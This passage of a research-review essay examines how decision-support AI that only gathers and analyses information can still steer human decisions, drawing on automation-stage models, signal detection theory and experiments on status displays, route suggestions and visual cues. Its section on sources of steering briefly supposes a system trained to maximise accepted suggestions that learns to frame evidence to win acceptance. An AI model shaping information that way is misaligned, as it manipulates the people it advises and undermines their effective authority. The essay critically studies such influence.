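# How AI that only gathers and analyses information can steer human decisions

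## The four stages of automation and the case for keeping AI to the first two

Decision support is the use of machines to collect, sort or interpret information for a person who then makes the decision. Such software marks suspicious areas on X-rays, ranks job applicants, estimates the chance that a borrower will default and summarises long case files in a page. The radiologist, manager or loan officer remains free to disagree with it. Designers, lawmakers and AI researchers have all treated this freedom as a safeguard, on the reasoning that people stay in charge as long as the machine only informs and a human decides.

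The safeguard depends on a line between informing and deciding. The best-known way of drawing it comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which parts of a job designers should automate, and how far. They began by observing that automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of work, so designers cannot give a machine the tasks it does well and expect the rest of the job to stay the same.

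### The four stages and their levels

Their model divides the work into four functions. **Information acquisition** covers sensing, collecting, highlighting, filtering and ordering raw information. **Information analysis** combines that information into an estimate, diagnosis, prediction, score or summary. **Decision selection** (called "action selection" in some papers) proposes or chooses an action, and **action implementation** carries it out. The first two functions are the early stages.

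Care after surgery can involve all four stages. A bedside monitor sounds an alert because the patient's blood pressure is falling and temperature is rising (information acquisition). Software combines those readings with laboratory results and displays a diagnosis of probable sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection (information analysis). A treatment module then proposes fluids and a particular antibiotic, and an infusion pump delivers them at a set rate. A hospital can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, the diagnosis might be fully automatic while the physician chooses the treatment unaided, or the reverse.

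Each function has its own scale, running from fully manual to fully automatic. In information acquisition, a modest level of automation puts incoming data in order or highlights part of it, and a higher level filters it. In information analysis, a simple program extends a trend line into the future, while a more ambitious one merges many measurements into a single value. For decision selection the model has ten levels, adapted from a scale that Sheridan and the engineer William Verplank published in 1978:

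1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines.
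10. It decides and acts without the person.

A doctor with the final say could be working at any level from 1 to 5, and arguably at 6. "The human decides" can therefore describe anything from a doctor filling in a blank order form to one clicking "approve" under a finished prescription.

### The original design advice

Parasuraman and colleagues judged automation first by how it affects the person's own performance, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Automating the early stages looks attractive on this test because no controller or nurse can watch every raw signal, and a machine that gathers and combines the signals frees their attention for the choice. The particular danger of automating decision selection is that a person who no longer weighs the evidence to make the choice tends to lose track of the situation, and is then poorly placed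 to notice a bad choice or take over when the machine breaks down.

People therefore remember the paper for advising designers to automate information heavily and keep automation of decisions low where mistakes are serious. Its actual advice has more conditions. High automation of the early stages requires reliable equipment, because a highlight in the wrong place draws the eye away from the right one. Highlighting and ordering leave the raw data visible, whereas filtering may not. For decisions, the appropriate level of automation depends on risk, which the three researchers define as the severity of an error multiplied by its probability. A routine choice where errors are minor is a good candidate for full automation, since a person who had to approve every such choice would have little attention left for serious ones. They also accept full automation of some grave decisions when there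 is no time for a human response, as when a nuclear reactor shuts itself down.

The four-stage model was meant for judging whether a person and a machine together would perform well, both in routine operation and after a failure. It did not rule out letting machines decide, guarantee that a machine confined to information would be harmless, or address power. People who want to keep humans in control of an AI system are using the distinction between the stages for a different purpose, which it may serve less well.

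Some specialists doubt the model even in its own field. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that their predictions fail to match what happens in real control rooms. Both sides want to bring in other ideas, such as teamwork and trust. Their objection is to predicting behaviour from the stage alone, and researchers still use the model's vocabulary. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025), for example, advises hospitals to choose the form of automation separately for data acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and implementation.

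### Where the stages run together

Suppose forty people are waiting in an emergency department, and a program lists them by estimated risk of sepsis. One engineer could classify the list as information acquisition, since it only puts existing records in order. Another could classify it as information analysis, since the order depends on an estimate. The doctor on shift, who has to see somebody next, will probably read the top line as advice to start there, which is decision selection. All three readings are consistent with how the model works. People choose where to look before they make what they think of as the decision, and the list plays a different role in each choice. It is background when the doctor decides whether to prescribe antibiotics, but it is a **recommendation**, meaning any output that names a preferred option or action, when the doctor decides whom to examine first.

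A risk score can also cross the line from information analysis into decision selection. A score of seven per cent doesn't specify an action, but if the hospital's protocol requires doctors to treat everyone above five per cent, the score works as an order. Whoever wrote the protocol has already made the choice that the score appears to leave open. Lists of options are just as hard to classify. A list of three antibiotics in alphabetical order is at level 3 of the decision scale, but putting the highest-rated one first moves the same list most of the way to level 4. The narrowing at level 3 is also the same operation as filtering in information acquisition, applied to actions instead of facts.

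Current classifications have the same problem. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a scheme for classifying how automation enters work tasks, puts assessments, labels, scores and forecasts in one category and selected plans, routes and schedules in another. Its checklist sensibly begins with the task's core output, but the waiting list above is both a set of scores and a schedule. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to software that helps people explore data through charts, and found only five of the levels in use. Several of these tools narrow the possible actions to a curated set. One of them, Dupo, which helps designers adapt charts to different screens, also has a module that suggests a single next step, so it operates at two levels.

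The clinical paper mentioned above groups clues, diagnoses and recommendations together as "assistance" because a person reviews all of them and may reject them. Slides from NASA keep the divide but reduce it to two questions, "what's going on" and "what do we do?" Displays can be divided in a similar way. A **status display** describes the situation ("probable sepsis") and leaves the action to the person, while a **command display** shows what to do ("start antibiotics"). Experimenters have compared the two directly.

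Three further terms describe what a machine can do without issuing a command. A **cue** is a mark that draws attention to one item or place and leaves the rest visible, such as a red box around a shadow on an X-ray. A **filter** is a rule that removes items before the person sees them. A mistaken cue is easier to correct than a mistaken filter, because a radiologist can look outside the red box but cannot look at an image that never reached the screen. **Framing** presents the same facts in different words, numbers, categories or emphasis. "Ninety of a hundred patients survive this operation" and "ten of a hundred die" report the same fact, but a surgeon might well expect patients to respond to them differently.

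### Measuring a change of mind

Someone who decides differently after looking at a machine's output may have learned something, or may just have become more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgments on uncertain evidence, separates the two. Under this theory, each case produces some strength of evidence in the judge's mind. In diagnosis, sick patients produce stronger evidence on average than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap. The judge says yes whenever the evidence passes their **evidence threshold**, the amount of evidence they require.

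Two observable rates reveal what is going on. The hit rate H is the share of sick patients whom the doctor calls sick. The false-alarm rate F is the share of healthy patients whom the doctor calls sick. From these, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for sensitivity, d′, and for the threshold, c:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

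Z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the doctor cannot tell sick from healthy at all, and larger values mean better discrimination. A c of zero favours neither answer. Negative values indicate a lenient threshold and a leaning towards yes, positive values a strict one. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

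In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, H is 0.933 and F is 0.309. The corresponding Z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, and c is −0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. A doctor with those rates who sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis, could become stricter without getting better at telling the patients apart.

| Threshold | H | F | d′ | c | Sick patients found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Correct overall |
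|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.933 | 0.309 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 93 | 278 | 72% |
| Neutral | 0.841 | 0.159 | 2.0 | 0 | 84 | 143 | 84% |
| Strict | 0.691 | 0.067 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 69 | 60 | 91% |

Overall accuracy rises from 72 to 91 per cent, but the doctor is no better at telling who has sepsis. Accuracy rises because the doctor rules out sepsis more often in a group where most people are healthy, which also means missing 24 more cases. A hospital that looked only at the last column would see the gain but not the missed cases. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies the same reasoning to family doctors deciding whether to refer patients for suspected cancer. A stricter threshold lowers both hits and false alarms. To raise hits while lowering false alarms, a doctor needs better evidence or more skill in interpreting it.

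This problem has come up in both courts and radiology. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which the wording of jury instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also recall that radiologists in the 1940s disagreed over the same X-rays. The disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers traced part of it to different thresholds. The remedy was to have radiologists read every image leniently and then reread the positive ones strictly.

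A shift in threshold is not always a fault, and here the mathematics helps again. If correct answers cost nothing, the threshold that minimises expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm / (p × cost of a miss) ]

where p is the probability, before the doctor examines the patient, that the patient is sick. With d′ at 2, p at 10 per cent and equal costs, the best c is about 1.1, which is very strict. If an accurate alert raises p to 50 per cent, the best c falls to 0, and the doctor is right to become more lenient. But c also falls from 1.1 to 0 if p stays at 10 per cent and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The probability is a matter of fact, on which a machine may know more than the doctor. The ratio of costs is a matter of what people care about. A flashing banner that carries no information about either could still move the threshold, and someone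 who saw only the doctor's answers could not tell which of the three had happened.

Signal detection theory cleanly separates sensitivity from threshold only if the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread, both when a signal is present and when it is absent. Researchers can test this assumption with confidence ratings, but not with simple yes-or-no answers. If the assumption is wrong, a change in threshold alone can make d′, the measure of sensitivity, appear to change.

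### Error, design and aim

An automated aid is also a detector, with a sensitivity and a threshold. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment with two alarm systems for spotting faulty products, one with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.6 and the other 1.05. Half the products were faulty, and a red signal was right 90 per cent of the time from the better system and 70 per cent from the worse. The experimenters gave both a neutral threshold, so that misses and false alarms were equally common. They could have made either system signal faults more or less often without changing its sensitivity.

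Because of that freedom, it helps to distinguish three sources of steering. Steering by error happens when the output is wrong. For example, a loose sensor reports a normal temperature, the patient drops down the list, and the doctor comes too late. Steering by design choice can happen even when every number is correct. Engineers may order the same waiting list by risk of death or by likely benefit from treatment, and the two orders will lead the doctor to see different patients first. Steering by aim happens when the system or its owner pursues an outcome and shapes the information to bring it about. A vendor with a drug to sell might set the sepsis alarm to go off early. A program trained to maximise the number of suggestions that doctors accept might come to present evidence in whatever way wins acceptance, even if nobody intended it.

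Each source of steering needs a different remedy. Better sensors and models reduce error, but they do not change the choice of ranking rule, and they may make deliberate steering more effective because people have good reason to trust a system that is usually right. Publishing the ranking rule lets people challenge it, but this offers less protection against an owner who picked the rule for its effect and can defend it on other grounds. In a single case, users may be unable to identify the source from the screen, because an alarm that goes off too early looks the same whether the cause is a calibration fault, a cautious engineer or a sales target.

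Researchers have mostly studied error, largely under the name **automation bias**, which means following an automated aid when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing something the aid fails to report. This definition assumes that the person has access to the other evidence. It therefore doesn't cover a doctor who accepts a correct but one-sided summary, or one who never learns of a patient because a filter removed them.

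Distinguishing two kinds of authority makes the safeguard's promise clearer. **Formal authority** is the recognised right to make the decision. The doctor has it in every example above, even when approving with one click. **Effective authority** is actual influence on the outcome, which can be measured by changing only the adviser's output and seeing how far the decisions change. If doctors treat 60 of 100 patients when the screen shows high risk, and 25 of the same 100 when it shows low risk, the display accounts for a difference of 35 patients, regardless of who has the right to decide under the hospital's rules. Economists have modelled how different parties can hold the two kinds of authority.

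An adviser is supposed to have some influence of this sort. Evidence on a screen would be useless to a doctor whose decisions never changed in response to it, and a large effect may mean only that the advice is good. But confining AI to the early stages guarantees only that a person keeps formal authority. Having the final say may not give that person effective authority.

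## Status displays compared with command displays

A status display that shows "probable sepsis" leaves the doctor to choose the treatment, while a command display shows "start antibiotics." If choosing the treatment gives people a real chance to catch mistakes, a false status should do less damage than a false command. Researchers have tested this by building aids that are sometimes wrong and comparing how people perform with each kind. Most of the evidence is therefore about aids that steer decisions through their errors, and it applies only indirectly to an aid whose owner wants a particular outcome.

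In an early comparison, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had students identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some saw only the aid's identification of the aircraft, some saw only a recommendation to engage or hold fire, and some saw both. All three groups benefited about equally when the aid was right, but a wrong recommendation did more harm than a wrong identification. This advantage for status information is notable because someone who believes an aircraft is hostile has little left to decide, so the two errors might be expected to do similar harm.

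### Route suggestions for airline pilots

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied a slower kind of decision. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, worked through four cases with bad weather on the planned route. Ten of them sketched their own alternatives on a map, and the computer filled in fuel use, arrival times and the best altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer showed a suggested route at the start, and they could still use the other tools. All three groups had the same weather data, and even the sketching group had considerable help with information analysis. The groups differed in how much help they had with decision selection.

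In the first case, every pilot flew north of the storm. Nine of the ten who received an automatic suggestion took the computer's route, as did nine of the ten who could ask for one, but only two of the ten sketchers did. Six sketchers kept further away from the storm. Layton and colleagues considered both choices reasonable, so the suggestion led nobody into a mistake. The case is closer to steering by design choice than to steering by error, because the designers had programmed the computer to look for a short route and to treat the weather forecast as fact.

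The pilots' spoken comments help explain why. Pilots who sketched their own route had to build it one leg at a time, which meant zooming in on the point where the aircraft could turn towards its destination. There they could see how close the short route came to the forecast storm, and they began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were given a finished route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed clear of the weather. The recommendation had changed which information they examined. Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow a label because the pilots did check the route, but at a scale where the problem was hard to see.

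Working without suggestions also had disadvantages. In the second case, all ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north around a storm, but four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind display.

In the third case, the computer's automatic suggestion ran between two severe thunderstorms in Texas, where such storms can grow and merge quickly, because the program ignored uncertainty in the forecast. One sketcher chose this route unprompted, compared with three of the pilots who could ask for suggestions and four of those who saw it automatically. The pattern fits the idea that a bad recommendation misleads pilots, but with ten pilots in a group, the difference between one and four could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value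 of about 0.3).

How those four pilots arrived at the bad route may be more informative than their number. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers, so they were hardly accepting the suggestion blindly. Several drew a western alternative, saw moderate turbulence along its last third, rejected it for that reason alone and fell back on the route already on the screen. One of them later admitted that he preferred the western route. The pilots were treating the suggestion as the default and holding the alternatives to a stricter standard.

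### False information about ice

People who recommend status displays most often have in mind an experiment that Sarter and Schroeder published in 2001. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the project it belonged to, which aimed to give pilots better information about ice on their aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can both cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power if the wing stalls, but pulls back and retracts the flaps if the tailplane stalls. It can be difficult to find out where the ice is. In the project's survey of 386 airline pilots, 93 per cent said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, although pilots cannot always see the tailplane from the cockpit.

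Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, which reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls. Eight approaches involved ice on the wing, eight involved ice on the tailplane, and four had none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Both displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

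With either display, pilots handled the ice better than those without an aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm with command displays and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues do not separate the two displays in their stall rates, but report that pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time with no aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information.

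Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable, and their results support that advice. But the pilots with status displays matter more to anyone who wants a machine only to inform, because nobody told these pilots what to do. They could feel the aircraft shaking, which was real evidence of where the ice was. Yet when the display gave the wrong location, they did worse than pilots who had only the shaking to go on. The location of the ice practically dictates the response, so a pilot who believed the display would reason soundly to the wrong action.

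The stall rates also give a rough measure of effective authority. Changing the information from accurate to inaccurate raised the stall rate by 71 percentage points, although only the pilots operated the controls.

How much an aid helps depends heavily on how often it is right. If pilots responded to right and wrong information as Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did, they would stall 53, 39 or 25 per cent of the time with aids that were right 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent without an aid. At the 70 per cent reliability used in the icing experiment, the displays would have caused more stalls than they prevented. They would have had to be right about 83 per cent of the time to do as well as no aid.

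Pilots would probably respond differently to aids of different reliability, since people learn which aids to doubt. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested the effect of reliability on eighteen students, who played a military simulation in which they had to match artillery units to enemy targets quickly. Their aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. One version only organised the relevant information, while three others proposed choices in different ways. When the more reliable aid was wrong, the students' accuracy fell more with each of the three versions that proposed choices than with the one that organised information. When the less reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell whether the aid proposed choices or only organised information.

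The advantage of showing only information therefore appeared with the better aid. This may be because people stop checking an aid that is usually right, and a proposal is easier to accept unchecked than a set of facts. Whatever the reason, designers cannot assume that status information is safe when the system producing it is poor.

Bragg and colleagues suggest, however, that a command display may be preferable when a pilot must respond to a problem immediately, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action. They favour a status display when there is more time, or when a wrong action would be very serious. A stall is both urgent and very serious, so their advice doesn't settle which display to show a pilot who is about to stall.

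### The claimed boundary between analysis and decision selection

These are small experiments on different tasks. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for a general pattern by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted an aid as more automated if it worked at a later stage, covered more stages or had a higher level within a stage. They expected more automation to improve routine performance but make people do worse when the automation failed. This hypothesis has become known as the **lumberjack effect**, after the saying that the higher the tree, the farther it falls.

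Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the team ranked the conditions from least to most automated and then ranked them again by how well people performed. They treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of conditions and asks whether the more automated one also had the better performance. Without ties, the formula is

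τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse. Ties require a correction. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people do best with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. More automation goes with better performance in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is tied, so the corrected tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. The team averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero.

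The method makes very different experiments comparable but discards the size of every effect. An experiment with two conditions can score only 1, 0 or −1, so a significant difference of two percentage points counts the same as one of fifty. An experiment with too few participants to detect a real effect scores 0.

On average, routine performance rose with the degree of automation (τ = 0.51, from 16 experiments). Performance after a failure fell (τ = −0.34, from nine), and so did situation awareness, people's grasp of what is happening in the system they are running (τ = −0.29, from 11). The team then looked at six experiments in which the more automated aid crossed from information analysis into decision selection. The trade-off looked much steeper in these, with a tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The team concluded that there is a critical boundary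 between the second and third stages. They explained it by a danger that Parasuraman and colleagues had warned of, that people who no longer make the choice themselves lose track of the situation.

Three of the six experiments are the aircraft identification, icing and artillery studies. The others are Cummings and Mitchell's 2007 study of people scheduling the work of several drones, and two studies from one research group, Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) and Manzey and colleagues (2012). The experiments' individual taus show where the figure of −0.90 comes from. A dash means that an experiment contributed no figure.

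| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | 0.71 | – | – |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 1 | – | – |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | 0 |
| Rovira and colleagues | 0.84 | – | – |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues | 0.91 | −0.82 | −0.71 |

The steep fall after a failure comes from only two experiments, which average −0.91. The same three people ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The result may still be right, but this is limited evidence for a general boundary. The meta-analysis team also looked for the boundary after seeing the data, along with several other possible explanations for why the experiments differed, and acknowledged that 18 experiments was a small number.

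Using the boundary to keep people in charge raises a further difficulty. "Failure" in that column means that the automation broke down completely and people had to do its job by hand, which tests whether they have kept their skills and their grasp of the situation. A doctor whose sepsis program has crashed faces that problem and knows it. Steering concerns a different problem, in which the program gives a wrong assessment of a patient with high confidence and the doctor may never find out.

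The meta-analysis counted cases of people following wrong advice, but it grouped them under situation awareness with questionnaires and other tests of what people knew. Only three of the six experiments have a situation awareness figure in its table, and only one of those figures is negative. The icing experiment measured the effect of wrong information more directly than most, but the table includes only its score for routine performance. The evidence that recommendations mislead people more than descriptions do therefore comes from the individual experiments, and the −0.90 adds almost nothing to it.

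### Do the findings hold in complex workplaces?

Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticise stage models, argue that the meta-analysis is weak evidence about workplaces such as nuclear control rooms. Only four of its 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance improved in the icing experiment, worsened in another of the four and did not change significantly in the other two. An experiment with air traffic controllers found no significant effect on anything it measured.

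They also doubt the ranking method, and aviation offers some support for their wider scepticism about ladders of automation. A working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and later abandoned them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on and off in many combinations, which do not form a single ladder from less automation to more.

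Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operators in a simulator of a complete nuclear control room. They compared four levels of automation for the operators' procedures. They had reported earlier that more automation in this experiment did not significantly change routine performance or workload, and that it improved situation awareness, which the lumberjack effect predicts would get worse.

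Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They argued that the experiment used an unsuitable kind of automation, lacked a proper measure of routine performance, assessed situation awareness badly and might have had too few participants. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion.

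Wickens and colleagues are right that finding no effect in one experiment, especially a small one, cannot refute a general pattern. But those who would base a safety rule on the pattern should have to show that it holds, and they have little evidence from experienced operators in realistic settings. Neither side's data settle the narrower question of how status displays compare with command displays, because the nuclear experiment varied how much of a procedure was automatic and did not compare a false description with a false instruction. The icing experiment remains the best evidence from professionals on that question, and it had nine pilots in each group.

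### Recommendations and the evidence threshold

All these experiments judged displays by how well people performed. A display could also change how much evidence people require before saying yes, which overall accuracy might not reveal. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such a change using signal detection theory's measures of sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c).

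The 290 participants, recruited online in Britain, looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The puzzles included words that hinted at themes that were not there. One group had no help. A second received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI system, a third received the recommendation with an explanation and signs of how uncertain it was, and a fourth received it with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation. The AI output, prepared in advance with the language model GPT-4, was right 70 per cent of the time. Everyone did ten practice puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

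Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity. The thresholds did differ. People without help were strict, with a c of about 1.16. A plain recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, a recommendation with exploration tools lowered it by 0.21, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Knowing more about the subject improved people's sensitivity but had no effect on their threshold, which led Benk and Miller to conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. (They measured knowledge among ordinary participants, so this is some way from a test of working professionals.)

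A shift of 0.19 is modest. If d′ were 1, for example, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.97 would raise the hit rate from about 25 to 32 per cent and the false-alarm rate from about 5 to 7 per cent. In Benk and Miller's example of a police investigation with thousands of files to check, two more false alarms in every hundred innocent matches could affect many people.

It is less clear whether the shift should be called a "bias". The participants without help were very strict and would have missed most of the themes that were present. If themes were present about half the time and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best threshold would be 0, and the recommendations moved people in the right direction. At a d′ of 1, accuracy would rise from about 60 to 62 per cent, a gain too small to detect reliably with ten puzzles per person in each phase.

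The lower threshold could also have a simpler cause than a change in people's standard of evidence. Strict judges rarely answer yes, so if the AI system recommended yes more often than they did, anyone who followed some of its recommendations would answer yes more often too. Their c would fall even if they judged every other puzzle as before. Comparing the puzzles where the system recommended yes with those where it recommended no would help to separate the two explanations. Either would count as influence, but the remedies differ. If people are copying the recommendations, the designer needs to get them to check, but if their standard has slipped, checking alone may not help because they will accept weaker evidence.

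The fifth group matters most for the safeguard because the AI gave its members information but no recommendation. They spent the longest on each puzzle, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation, and their sensitivity improved most between the two phases. Their threshold was 0.09 lower than that of people with no help, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.137). Benk and Miller take this to mean that exploring evidence without a recommendation doesn't change people's thresholds, which is one argument for the design approach known as evaluative AI.

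The result doesn't establish that the true effect is zero. A p-value above 0.05 means only that a difference of this size could plausibly arise by chance if it were. The standard error was 0.06, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to +0.03, which includes both zero and the full −0.19 that Benk and Miller found for a plain recommendation.

A significant result for one design and a nonsignificant result for the other also do not show that the two designs differ from each other. The gap between them is 0.10. If the groups were of similar size, the standard error of that gap would again be about 0.06, giving a p-value of roughly 0.10. To show that exploration without a recommendation leaves the threshold practically unchanged, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a shift is harmless and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Narrowing the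 confidence interval to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would require about five and a half times as many participants with the same design, or about 1,600.

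## How highlighting and filtering change what people find

The people in Benk and Miller's experiment could read all sixteen words before they answered. But a radiologist reading a mammogram or a soldier watching a hillside cannot examine every part of it with equal care, so a machine that picks out places to look can influence their decisions without describing the situation.

### How a cue changes a search

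A red circle or an arrow draws the eye, so people examine the marked place first. They may then stop searching elsewhere sooner than they would have without the mark. A mark, or the lack of one, may also sway their judgment of whether what they have found is really a target. A radiologist can thus miss a tumour by ending the search too early, or by seeing its shadow and dismissing it. Telling radiologists to look at the whole image might prevent the first error, but it will not prevent the second.

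A standard model of visual search makes the distinction clearer. Suppose someone checks n objects one at a time and each check takes T seconds. On average the target turns up halfway through, so

search time = a + nT/2

where a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. If there is no target, a thorough person checks everything, which takes a + nT. A perfect cue leaves one object to check, which takes a + T.

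In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (2022), Warden, Wickens and colleagues asked 24 people to find objects built from toy bricks in a room that held 32 of them. The participants wore a headset that overlays images on the wearer's view. An arrow that always pointed to the correct object cut the average search time from 10.2 to 4.87 seconds and the error rate from 18.8 to 7.3 per cent. The times fit the search model if each check takes about 0.33 seconds and the fixed time, a, is about 4.6 seconds. The arrow saved almost all the time spent searching and did not change the time spent confirming the find, but a person who trusts the arrow may also confirm less carefully.

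### Stopping too soon

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, used marks that were sometimes wrong. Their 163 participants looked for a letter T among Ls on a mottled background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle on every display with a T and on half of the displays without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75 per cent of the time for one group and 25 per cent for the other. Nobody told the participants how accurate the circles were.

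| | No marks | Reliable marks (75%) | Unreliable marks (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found when marked | – | 89% | 84% |
| Targets found when the mark was elsewhere | – | 42% | 62% |
| Targets found overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Time taken to say correctly that a marked display had no target | 4.4 s (same displays, unmarked) | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

Reliable marks helped overall, but when a reliable system marked the wrong letter, people found only 42 per cent of the targets, compared with 63 per cent for people who had no marks. They also spent about a quarter less time on marked displays that contained no target, which is the evidence for **early quitting**, or ending a search sooner than one otherwise would. The same group was also faster on unmarked displays (3.5 seconds compared with 4.4), so some of the change was a general habit of searching less.

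It was partly reasonable for participants to stop searching early. When the circled letter turned out to be an L, the chance that a target was somewhere else, calculated from the proportions in the experiment, was one in five with reliable marks and three in seven with unreliable ones, compared with one in three for people who had no marks. Participants' estimates were close, at 23 and 37 per cent. Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5 and 37.5 per cent, but those are shares of all marked displays, including the ones where the mark was right. People with reliable marks therefore had good reason to think a target elsewhere was less likely. But saving a second per image is not worth missing a tumour, and Moher and colleagues note that a fuller search would have had little downside for these participants except the extra time.

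Expectation may be only part of the explanation. In an earlier experiment by Moher, a conspicuous item that was never the target also made people stop searching early, even though it carried no information about the rest of the display. In an eye-tracking study by Drew and colleagues, people looked at less of the display when it contained marks.

### Missing the more important target

A correct cue can also lead people away from something that matters more. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) describes an experiment in which sixteen people, half of them military, searched hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. Glasses imitated a helmet display, in which an arrow pointed towards every tank but never a soldier. On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also lay near a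 tank or a soldier. It never had an arrow, although it stood out better from the background than the other targets and the experimenters had told everyone that reporting it took priority.

Participants found the device 72 per cent of the time when it was near a soldier, and 53 per cent of the time when it was near a tank marked with an arrow. The arrow was accurate, so the steering came from the designers' choice of which kind of object to mark. That choice made people less likely to find the object they most needed to report.

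The procedure may have exaggerated the effect. Participants could report only one object per trial, so anyone who reported the tank could not go on to find the device. The arrow affected which target people reached first, which matters when time is short or one discovery ends the search. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have stopped looking if the trial had continued.

Later evidence is weaker. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran three experiments with an uncued, high-priority target, one on a desktop screen, one with an augmented-reality headset and one in virtual reality. In all three, people missed the important target slightly more often when the routine target had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with the data from 119 people pooled (p = 0.14). Warden points out that the important target appeared on few trials,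 which makes an effect hard to detect. Still, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 percentage point fewer errors to 10 points more, so an effect as large as the 19 points in the 1998 experiment looks unlikely for these tasks.

### Judging what the search has found

A further experiment with toy bricks comes close to isolating the effect on judgment. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search a room containing 48 models. For half of the participants, the cue was wrong on 17 per cent of trials. On those trials, it led to a model that resembled the target, but the target was not in the room, so the correct response was to report it absent. Nobody could therefore have missed the target by stopping the search early.

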